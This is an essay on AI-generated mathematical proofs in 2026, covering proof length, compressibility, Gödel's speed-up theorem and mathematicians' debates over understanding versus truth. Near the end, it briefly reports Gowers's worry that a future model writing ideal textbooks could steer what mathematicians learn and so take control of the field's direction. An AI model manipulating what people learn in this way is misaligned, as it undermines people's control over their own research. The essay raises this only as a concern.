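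A person who would take 97 years to read the original could read the new version at the same pace in a little over five months. Both prove the same theorems, so more than 99 per cent of the original code was unnecessary. Its length came from how the AI had written the proof and had little to do with how hard the Riemann hypothesis is.

Sernau's team also posted an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines. So the people who had done the most to shorten the proof made it four times longer when they wanted others to read it. The proof that 0 + n = n shows why. The version with induction took four lines, but this also works:

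```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by omega
```

The command `omega` calls a general procedure for simple arithmetic. The proof is now very short, but it no longer shows that the result depends on induction. Shortening a proof helps a reader when it removes repetition, but not when it removes the reasons.

AI researchers have mostly worked on the length of proofs, which a program can measure. In 2025 a team at Meta trained a language model called ProofOptimizer to shorten Lean proofs. The model proposes a shorter version, Lean confirms that it is still a proof, and the model learns from its successes, so it needs no examples written by people. It cut the length of AI-written proofs by 87 per cent for problems from school competitions and by 57 per cent for problems from a harder university competition. The shorter proofs also took less time to check. The AI-written proofs therefore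 contained a lot of padding, but the results don't show that people found the shorter ones easier to understand.

A program can translate each formal step of a Lean proof into an English sentence, but the result is as long as the code and still lacks an overall plan. Alpöge's enormous prose version, which he dismissed as slop, was an extreme case. Rubinstein's guide is more useful because it leaves things out and marks where it has done so.

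In December the work moved from websites to lecture theatres. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a talk in Cambridge on 1 December, where Thorne, an expert on the Langlands programme, spoke about the proof. On the same day, Cook (2026) wrote in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that attention was now on the extended hypothesis.

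### Why some proofs were easier to digest

The length of a proof predicts surprisingly little about how hard it is to understand. Experts unpacked 199 pages on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in about two weeks, while the three-line counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture kept mathematicians busy for longer. Length matters at the extremes, since nobody could have read 17 million lines, but it was also the easiest obstacle to remove, which took Sernau's team five days.

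A written paper helps people understand a machine proof, but it isn't enough. OpenAI published papers on both the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge theorem that Kim uses, and seven weeks later Kim still did not know whether anyone had fully understood the Hodge paper. Having a human author to ask doesn't guarantee quick understanding either. People digested the quasi-Riemann proof, which an AI model found, much faster than Alpöge's proof, which has a human author.

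The cases best fit the view that a machine proof is easier to understand when its ideas are familiar. Dunn and Radziwiłł recognised their own techniques in the quasi-Riemann proof, and number theorists knew the fields behind the unit-distance counterexample. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also uses known mathematics, but it draws on several large theories at once, and few people know all of them well. This pattern rests on a handful of famous results, which attracted far more readers than most theorems do. At least six new accounts of the nine pages on Siegel zeros appeared within about two months, but there are too few specialists to do the same for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release.

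Mathematicians disagree about who should do the rest of the explaining. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of what they did and which steps are new, and that OpenAI has not provided one. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, instead set up a public site where anyone from students to professors can improve OpenAI's write-ups and fill in missing citations. But volunteers usually get little credit for explaining somebody else's theorem, a problem Jaffe and Quinn described in 1993. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded a new proof. Without such rewards, mathematicians will probably keep rewriting the proofs of famous theorems and leave many others, perhaps including Kim's, as they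 are.

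## Could some theorems have no proof that a human can understand?

Some AI proofs may stay unexplained only because explaining them brings little credit. It would be more troubling if some theorems had no proof that a person could follow.

In one sense such theorems certainly exist. With a finite alphabet, only finitely many proofs have fewer than a trillion symbols, but any useful system of axioms has infinitely many theorems. So infinitely many theorems have no proof that short, as Calude and Staiger note in *Long and short proofs*. Most of these theorems are dull. For example, the correct sum of two trillion-digit numbers takes more than a trillion symbols just to state. Calude and Staiger stress that a long proof doesn't make a theorem important.

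There are also short theorems with only long proofs, which are more worrying. If we could compute a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem, a program could determine whether a given statement has a proof by trying every string up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for arithmetic, so whatever limit we compute, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it.

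### A sentence about its own proofs

Kurt Gödel found a way to construct examples, also in 1936. They depend on the choice of axioms. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and induction. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰. Let G be this sentence:

> Peano arithmetic has no proof of G with fewer than a googol symbols.

Arithmetic can express G even though it is only about numbers. Gödel had shown how to give every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns "this is a proof of that" into a statement about numbers. He had also shown how to write a sentence that refers to its own code number. The arithmetical version of G is fairly short, because we can write a googol as 10¹⁰⁰.

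1. **G is true.** Suppose it were false. Then Peano arithmetic would have a proof of G with fewer than a googol symbols. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation. So it could also prove that G has such a short proof, which is the negation of G. Peano arithmetic would then contradict itself. If it is consistent, G must be true.
2. **Peano arithmetic can prove G.** There are only finitely many strings with fewer than a googol symbols. Peano arithmetic can go through them all and confirm that none is a proof of G.
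3. **Every such proof is enormous.** G is true, so no proof of it in Peano arithmetic has fewer than a googol symbols.

*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a theorem of Pavel Pudlák's that gives a much shorter proof than the search in step 2. By this theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, and the proof of this is no longer than a fixed power of n. G follows from a statement of this kind, so its shortest proof has between a googol symbols and a fixed power of a googol. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write out even a googol symbols.

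Yet step 1 took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. If we add this assumption as an axiom, step 1 becomes a short formal proof of G. Most mathematicians accept the assumption because Peano arithmetic's axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers, and ordinary set theory proves it.

Gödel's speed-up theorem concerns a series of formal systems: arithmetic that deals only with numbers, a stronger version that also deals with sets of numbers, one that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each version has much shorter proofs of some theorems that the version below can already prove. No computable function of the shorter proof's length limits how long the weaker system's proof must be. For some theorems, the weaker system's shortest proof is more than a million times as long, and for some it is longer than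 10 to the power of the shorter proof's length. Gödel measured length by the number of steps and never published a proof of his claim. Buss gave the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

The same thing happens with statements that don't mention proofs. Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, considers lists of branching diagrams called trees, whose points are labeled from 1 to 6. The first tree has at most one point, the second at most two, and so on. The statement is that in any long enough list, some tree fits inside a later one with its labels and branching intact. A weak system can in principle prove this by naming a sufficient length and checking every list. But Friedman shows that in one well-studied system, the number of symbols in any proof is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The statement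 does have a short proof in a somewhat stronger system.

So a theorem with only enormous proofs in one system may still be easy to understand, as G is. But a new axiom helps only if people have reasons to believe it that don't depend on the theorem, as they do for the consistency of Peano arithmetic in the case of G. Adding the theorem itself as an axiom would give it a one-line proof without helping anyone understand it. Sometimes a new concept is enough, as colour was for the dominoes on the chessboard. Nobody can list every concept that people might invent, so it's hard to see how anyone could prove that a theorem has no proof that a human can understand.

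### The 200-terabyte proof

Ordinary mathematics may still contain theorems that are true for no reason beyond a long list of cases. A small puzzle shows what such a list looks like. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to 5 into two parts so that neither contains a solution of a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. If 1 goes on the left, then 2 must go on the right, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must go on the left, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must go on the right. This splits the numbers from 1 to 4, but 5 cannot go on either side, because 1 + 4 = 5 rules out the left and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out the right.

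The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains a solution to a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split in this way and those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

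The first half is easy to check, since a computer can confirm a successful split in a second. For the second half, Heule and colleagues first discarded triples that could not affect the answer. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can place it last, on whichever side breaks up the triple. Repeating this step left 3,745 numbers. Placing one number rarely forces the next, as it did in the small puzzle, so the program has to guess, follow the consequences until two of them conflict, and then try a different guess. The researchers divided the work into a million cases and each case into many smaller ones. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

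The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes, as much as the text of about 200 million long books. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". They published a 68-gigabyte file that anyone can use to regenerate and check the proof.

They also found part of the reason. In every successful split of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are on one side, and 625 and 7,800 are on the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't go on either side, just like 5 in the small puzzle. This explains the last step, but not why those four numbers have to be where they are. Only the search shows that they do.

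### Is there anything more to find?

One could ask why every split must eventually fail, or why the first failure is at 7,825. The first question may well have a good answer. For a + b = c, Issai Schur proved over a century ago that splits eventually fail for any number of parts, and his argument is short. For a² + b² = c², Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira proved in 2023 that however we divide the whole numbers into finitely many parts, one part contains two members of some Pythagorean triple. It is harder to prove that one part contains all three, but a theorem showing this would explain, without any giant search, why splits fail.

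Such a theorem would probably not give the number 7,825, which may be an accident of how the triples overlap. As weak evidence for this, Heule and colleagues found that their list of conditions behaves somewhat like a random one, and that a method designed for random lists worked best once they had adjusted it. If the exact number is an accident, the case check may be all there is to know about it.

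Nobody has shown, however, that the proof has to be so long. We can prove a lower limit on the length of a proof of G, but 200 terabytes is only the length of the proof that one search produced. The researchers' first approach would have taken about 300,000 processor hours, and better rules for choosing cases reduced this to 35,000. Their proof format allows new definitions, so a far shorter proof might exist in the same format. Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem has a human-readable proof. They also raise the possibility that, for splits into more than two parts, each number of parts might have its own limit, with proofs that grow so fast that set theory cannot prove the general statement.

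### Is important mathematics always compressible?

Few people will mind if 7,825 has no deeper explanation, but it would matter much more if a central theorem had none. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) offer some grounds for optimism in *Compression is all you need*, where they argue that the mathematics people discover and value is the small part of formal mathematics that definitions and lemmas can compress. Their basic example is decimal notation, which can express a googol in 101 digits instead of a googol tally marks.

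They tested the idea on about 460,000 entries in Mathlib. For each entry they compared its length as written with its length after replacing every term by its definition and every cited lemma by its proof, all the way down. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length, but the written length barely changed. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, which is more than a googol. People wrote it and can read it. (Unlike the limit for G, this doesn't rule out a shorter proof from scratch.)

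Aksenov and colleagues expect most of formal mathematics to resist such compression. For example, some theorems state that a long list of yes-or-no conditions cannot all hold at once. The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, proved in 2016, has this form. For typical lists, computer scientists believe that the shortest proofs amount to trying nearly every combination. Aksenov and colleagues say that much shorter proofs would contradict the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but a short proof could exist and still be hard to find. Their argument needs the stronger conjecture that some of these lists have no short proof at all, which most experts also believe.

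The optimistic argument is that people ask important questions using concepts such as "prime" and "dimension", which earlier mathematicians kept because these concepts made arguments shorter. A question in those terms is more likely than an arbitrary one to have an answer in the same terms.

Mathlib is limited as evidence because it contains only theorems people have managed to prove and write down. Those would all be compressible even if important theorems in general were not. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes how people adopted notation that reduces complexity, such as 2 × 7 for a sum of seven 2s. This fits the suspicion that compressibility reflects human limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) compare the growth of mathematics to evolution, in which chance also played a part. They suggest that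 a theorem may matter only because of its place in the mathematics people happen to have built.

A short, natural statement can also require a long proof. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Aksenov and colleagues ask in a footnote what we should say if its shortest proof had 10¹⁰⁰ lines. They leave the question open, and their compression data cannot rule out such a length. The conjecture is simple to state because we have the words "even" and "prime", and we can infer little from that about the length of its proof.

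AI systems have limits too, so no AI will ever produce a googol-line proof. Barkeshli and colleagues suppose that an AI might work on a scale a million times larger than a person's, which they call small compared with the whole of formal mathematics. If people can follow a proof of a thousand pages, a proof a million times as long has a billion. An AI could perhaps prove an important theorem whose shortest proof was in that range, but people would never be able to follow the proof.

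### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

Early signs suggest that people could understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which once looked like a possible example of a theorem with no humanly understandable proof because it is easy to state and had resisted proof for 167 years. Torres reports that on the day of the announcement the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao had a similar first impression. If they are right, the proof consists largely of concepts that people invented and that some already understand. Sernau's team has also made the proof far shorter.

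This is good but not conclusive evidence that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof that humans can understand. A reader may know every theory an argument uses and still not see why the combination works. Both men also commented within hours of the release, before anyone could have read much of it.

It is much weaker evidence about important theorems in general. Alpöge guided the search with ideas he knew, and Claude had learned its mathematics mostly from human writing. Such a search is likely to find a proof built from familiar theories if one exists, and to miss any other kind. The same bias affects OpenAI's October release. Some of the problems the model could not solve may need only a better idea, while others may have no proof of manageable length, and we can't tell which are which from the model's failure.

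## Is the theorem or the understanding the point of mathematics?

In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham told Scientific American that it would be discouraging to ask a computer whether the Riemann hypothesis was correct and learn that it was, but that he would not be able to understand the proof. If an important theorem has no proof that people can follow, they will always be in that position. How much this matters depends on what they want from mathematics. Mathematicians debated what they want from it publicly for much of 2026, often mixing this question with arguments about credit and jobs.

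### Why a solved problem might only be a proxy

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, Tao posted the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on his blog. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed it. They describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians measure how well they understand their subject. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other people then discussed and simplified, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook.

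On this view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If an AI system solves a problem without giving people any ideas they can use, the solution is no longer a sign of understanding. The medallists fear that companies could "destroy fertile ground" by producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster. But they think AI could also speed up genuine understanding, and they don't reject it.

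In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues that mathematicians created value by inventing concepts, but the profession rewarded only theorems. Theorems worked as a proxy for concepts because a hard theorem almost always needed a new one. Bessis made his name by proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups. He thinks his better work was a pair of definitions, one of which made that proof possible, but he never submitted the preprint containing them to a journal. If an AI can prove such a conjecture without inventing a new concept, the proof no longer shows that somebody has had a good idea.

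Months before Alpöge's announcement, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He expected the public to conclude that AI had beaten mathematicians, who would look like sore losers if they replied that nobody understood the proof. He also argues that unintelligible proofs, even correct ones, "aren't accretive to the mathematical corpus". That is too strong, because anyone can now run Miller's primality test without assuming GRH or using any ideas from the proof. But Bessis is right about the ideas, which nobody can reuse until somebody extracts them from the code.

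The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes a more moderate position. It grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The working group says that proofs give both certainty and an understanding of why a result is true, and does not rank the two. It also says understanding matters for a practical reason, because people need expert knowledge to use mathematics well and to come up with worthwhile new questions. But in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris, a member of the group, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal.

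The day after OpenAI released its 722 papers, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics denied that they advanced mathematics. Its four-paragraph *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls for a science that "centers human understanding" but does not explain why the papers could not contribute to such a science. Two weeks later, specialists had explained the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and others had extended it to all number fields. The association had a stronger case against the release as a whole, since most of the papers got no such attention.

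### Complaints about credit and jobs

Many of these groups' objections would remain even if every AI proof were perfectly clear. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without citing the earlier work that made them possible. The Leiden group wants credit and responsibility to belong only to people, and worries that hiring and funding will favour researchers with access to the best models. The Association for Human Mathematics is mainly concerned with authority. It points out that nobody in mathematics had asked for the release, and that OpenAI's own advisory group had said companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

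Some replies are also about credit. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities have long judged people by their publication lists. It would be strange, he says, to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He counts more than 7,200 signatures on the declaration by 16 September, and thinks its organisers missed a chance to change what the profession rewards. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes the same difficulty for hiring committees, which have used a journal's prestige to judge a paper and the paper to judge its author. Neither is a reliable indicator any more.

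These complaints are serious, but they can't settle whether understanding is the point of mathematics. A company could cite everybody properly and still publish a proof that no one can follow, or it could publish a clear proof and still put many mathematicians out of work.

### The case for more truth

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor of mathematics at Oxford, considers the proposal that mathematicians should keep AI away from certain problems to preserve the human process of discovery. If solving these problems would benefit the public, mathematicians would be withholding that benefit. If it would not, they have to explain why the public should pay them to work on the problems. He asks us to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they learn so much from running experiments. A coachman threatened by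 the first cars could similarly have argued that the real purpose of travel was to see the scenery.

Juhász also values understanding, but thinks it can come after the proof. A readable proof from an AI gives people new techniques to study and generalise, which a bare yes or no would not. Most solved problems also lead to deeper ones. He adds that until recently most mathematicians greatly admired problem solving, and many regarded theories as a means to it. The claim that problems are only proxies began to circulate widely once AI could solve them.

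Thurston made that claim in 1994, so mathematicians did not invent it to console themselves. The cancer analogy also has a weakness, because a theorem in pure mathematics rarely helps people as directly as a drug, which can benefit a patient even if nobody knows how it works. Juhász's own examples of mathematics that has helped cancer research, such as dynamics and partial differential equations, are whole theories that people had to learn before they could apply them. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises a July talk in which Tao said that engineers and physicists don't dig through the latest papers, because "they want the textbooks". He added that AI is good at mathematics largely because people spent centuries writing textbooks. So if the aim is public benefit, much of it depends on understanding.

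The medallists had not asked for a ban, but Juhász is still right to oppose one, because a proof has to be found before anyone can understand it.

Other defenders care less about whether understanding follows. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appears alongside Doğan's, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". His example is finding one's longitude at sea, once a great scientific problem, which anyone with GPS can now do without expertise. Nguyen thinks that people who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds them. He adds that mathematicians have always used theorems they had not fully digested, so verified machine proofs give them more tools. This is a good defence of black-box use, but a sailor wants only a position, and the analogy doesn't fit the many mathematicians who also want to know why a theorem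 holds.

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has defended machine proofs for much longer. He lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, and has complained that his colleagues' preference for pencil-and-paper proofs holds mathematics back. Around 1990 he and Herbert Wilf developed a method by which a computer can prove a large class of formulas for sums. For instance, the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ, as in row 3, where 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. One can explain this by noting that the numbers in the row count the ways to choose none, one, two or more of n things, and since each thing is either in or out, there are 2ⁿ choices altogether. Wilf and Zeilberger's method instead produces the fraction −k/(2(n + 1 − k)). With this fraction, one can show in a few lines of algebra that if each row is divided by 2ⁿ, every row has the same total, which must be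 1 because row 0 has total 1.

That proof is short and anyone can check it. It doesn't mention choosing things, but the same method works on thousands of formulas for which nobody knows a counting argument. In a 1993 essay, *Theorems for a Price*, Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would often settle for less than certainty. He imagined a paper from about 2100 that shows the Goldbach conjecture to be true with probability above 0.99999 and estimates that complete certainty would cost $10 billion. He was right that machines would take over much of the proving, but he expected certainty to become expensive, and explanations have turned out to be scarcer. By November 2026, a university server could recheck the short proof of the Riemann hypothesis in an afternoon.

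### Mathematicians who want both

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, rejects the choice. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and regard understanding as a very important means to that, to those who want understanding and use problems to get it. He thinks having both kinds has been good for mathematics, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament.

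He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which in the simplest case means showing that two neighbouring cubes never differ by a cube. He wrote out the differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, then the differences between those, and so on:

- 1, 7, 19, 37, 61
- 6, 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6, 6

He found that nth powers always lead to a constant row like this, with n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) repeated. This never gave him a proof, but when he later studied polynomials, he understood them much better for having discovered the pattern himself. Gowers's experience supports the medallists' claim that people learn from working on problems. But Euler had solved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so a solved problem can still teach a student who does not look up the answer,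 though it is harder to persuade a researcher to spend years on one.

Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité is closer to the medallists but does not share their conclusion. He most values creating concepts and explaining why things are true. But in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) will not treat all theorem proving as a proxy for something else, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable by itself. If an AI settled a question about configuration spaces that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he would regard the work as unfinished until he saw why the answer was true. He presents this as his own taste, not as a guide to allocating research funding. Dongryul Kim's mixed reaction to the Hodge theorem fits Idrissi's position better than it fits either extreme.

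### An oracle that only answers yes or no

We can test the two views by imagining an oracle that truthfully answers yes or no to any precise mathematical question. It could tell mathematicians whether any theorem they thought to ask about was true. Most of them would surely still ask why, so true theorems cannot be all they want.

But almost everyone would use the oracle, even people who care only about understanding. Someone planning to prove a theorem by way of a difficult lemma could first ask whether the lemma is true, and avoid ten years of work on a false one. Bare answers would therefore help people find explanations. This counts against the medallists' suggestion that a flood of true-or-false statements could be harmful in itself. Any harm would have to come from how people respond to the answers, for example by losing interest in the questions.

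A patient user could even extract a proof. The user could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof of fewer than four million characters, and then whether the first such proof in alphabetical order begins with a character from the first half of the character set. Seven questions are enough to pick one character out of 128, so at most 28 million questions would yield the whole proof. The user would then know every step but be no better off than the readers who opened Alpöge's files on 20 November. The user couldn't ask for the clearest proof instead, because "clear" has no precise mathematical definition. The user would already need a good deal of understanding to know which questions would yield an explanation.

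The oracle is also a harsher test than the AI systems of 2026. Claude and OpenAI's models produce proofs without requiring 28 million questions, and specialists quickly recognise ideas in some of those proofs.

### A proof that everyone could follow and Grothendieck did not want

Understanding can disappoint people too. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about the number of solutions that equations have over finite fields. For an equation like y² = x³ − x modulo a prime p, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. Modulo 5, for example, there are seven solutions, so the difference is 2, which is less than 2√5, or about 4.5. The last of Weil's conjectures, called the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, predicts exactly how large such differences can be for varieties of any dimension.

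Alexander Grothendieck, who had rebuilt algebraic geometry partly to prove Weil's conjectures, wanted to derive the last of them from a set of "standard conjectures" about the smaller varieties inside a variety. He expected the standard conjectures to also support a large theory of what he called motives, but he could not prove them. In 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved Weil's last conjecture without them.

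One of Deligne's key steps adapts a trick that Robert Rankin used in 1939. Suppose we want to show that a number is no larger than predicted, but can prove only that the number and each of its powers are at most ten times too large. If the number were 1 per cent too large, its 300th power would be about 20 times too large, which contradicts the bound. The same argument rules out any excess, however small, so the number is no larger than predicted.

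Experts could follow Deligne's proof and teach it, and it helped him win a Fields Medal. But Deligne has recalled that Grothendieck took little interest in it. A proof using motives would have excited Grothendieck because it would have meant that the theory of motives existed, whereas this one relied on a trick. So understanding a proof is a different goal from having the theory one hoped for, and Deligne's proof achieved only the first. De Toffoli and Duede would call it a genuine solution, but Grothendieck still had reason to be disappointed.

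More than fifty years later, nobody has proved the standard conjectures in general. It is hard to say whether Deligne's shortcut reduced the incentive to try or the conjectures are simply very difficult. But Deligne extended his methods in a second paper in 1980, and mathematicians have relied on it ever since. In 2002 Milne proved that one of the standard conjectures holds for all abelian varieties if the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties. If OpenAI's theorem is right, an AI proof that perhaps nobody understands has therefore supplied part of the theory Grothendieck wanted.

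### Did AI spoil the Navier-Stokes problem?

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used the Navier-Stokes problem to argue that an AI solution can spoil a problem as a source of further advances. He said that knowing whether a smooth flow can blow up would have little direct practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids and know how far to trust the results. He valued the problem mainly for the methods people would develop while solving it. Until recently he had expected AI to help people solve it in a way that prepared the next round of progress. He now thought an AI might produce most of the solution first, in a form that left little for others to build on.

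A bad solution could do this by removing the reward for a good one, much as Jaffe and Quinn feared unproved claims would. Bessis, for example, announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped some young mathematician would do it, but later realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

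He describes a larger example from early 2026. Volunteers had been working for years on a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. They wanted general definitions that Mathlib could include and others could reuse. The company Math Inc drew on their work and then released its own formal proof, about 200,000 lines long, with no reusable parts. Somebody still had to write those parts, but could no longer be the first to formalise the theorems. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies were less likely to wreck.

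Navier-Stokes looked at first like another such case. In June, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* reported that progress, slow for a quarter-century, might be about to speed up. By early September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a related result that Lean had accepted, with an AI-written explanation that Buckmaster called barely readable. He told Scientific American that they were going through it step by step to write a version for other researchers when rumours of their work reached OpenAI. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI then concentrated on an often-ignored part of the official problem, the version with an outside force. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says its effort began on 1 September after a rumour that it later connected to the pair. The race interrupted the pair's work on their explanation, which was the kind of careful writing that Tao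 hoped for.

OpenAI's proof evidently did not put mathematicians off the problem, however. Ten weeks later, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their blowup with no outside force. The many rewritings of the proof about Siegel zeros show that an AI solution can also attract people to a subject.

These cases don't refute Tao's argument, because OpenAI had left the more famous half of the Navier-Stokes problem open. People could still hope to be the first to solve it, and the two who succeeded had started before OpenAI did. Nobody has that incentive now, but questions remain, such as whether blowup happens only for very special flows or for typical ones. It is too early to tell whether Tao's fear is right in this case, but it will have proved wrong if people keep working on such questions over the next few years and the answers bring new methods.

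### If an AI can explain any proof on demand

If AI systems learn to explain their proofs well, the two views might seem to no longer conflict. Gowers gives the clearest version of this argument, though he worries about its conclusion. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published in July, he imagined a future in which AI has solved a great many problems, formal checks have confirmed the solutions, and a language model will explain any of them in as much detail as a reader wants. He asked whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and if so why.

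One reason to object to AI proving theorems would be that it takes the fun out of mathematics. Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he finds it hard to argue that everybody should wait many times longer for results because a tiny fraction of people enjoy the struggle. Michael Harris took up the scenario in *mathematics is not rational really*, on Silicon Reckoner, but his discussion there of whether only people can be authors is about credit.

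Gowers worries mainly about losing the knowledge that mathematicians share. Suppose a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else. Their papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts. The literature would be far larger than today's, but almost all of it would be like the areas of mathematics that now survive only in old papers. An explanation on demand helps a person who knows enough to ask for it, but people need shared knowledge to discuss mathematics, correct one another and decide what to do next.

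Gowers also raises the best objection to his own argument. A future model might write the ideal textbook for each reader, and might teach many people the same topics so they could discuss them with each other. He thinks a model capable of such social engineering would create safety problems. The model would also choose what mathematicians learn, so Caraiani's hope that people will keep control of the direction of mathematics would depend on the model, even if everyone understood everything it taught.

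AI has not yet produced a proof that no mathematician can explain. Idrissi finds that current models write paragraphs that look reasonable, but the text as a whole lacks direction, with a page on elementary details and only a passing mention of the key point. Buckmaster had the same trouble with Navier-Stokes. People still have to do the explaining. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem and another comes to understand the solution and explains it to everyone else, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second.

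### What the Clay Institute pays for

The Clay Mathematics Institute wants proofs for understanding as well as certainty, but the rules for its million-dollar prizes do not require anyone to explain why a theorem is true. A solution must appear in a respected refereed journal or an equivalent outlet, and mathematicians must generally accept it two years later. These conditions are good at catching mistakes.

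The institute wants more than a yes or a no, though. It will pay for an answer in either direction on Navier-Stokes and on P versus NP, but for the other problems, a counterexample earns the full prize only if it settles the matter. If the problem survives with a minor change, the finder may get only a small award. So if somebody had found a single zero off Riemann's line, the institute's advisers could have asked whether a slightly weaker hypothesis was still worth proving.

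The only Millennium Prize awarded so far shows that mathematicians can come to understand a winning proof even when the rules don't require it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Three teams of mathematicians worked through it over the next few years and wrote detailed accounts. In 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered Perelman the million dollars for his proof, though others had explained it, and he turned it down.

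Because of the waiting period, no 2026 result can earn a prize before the second half of 2028. The Riemann hypothesis faces a further obstacle, because Alpöge released code but no paper. Someone will have to write an argument that a journal will publish, and the referees will presumably want one they can read.
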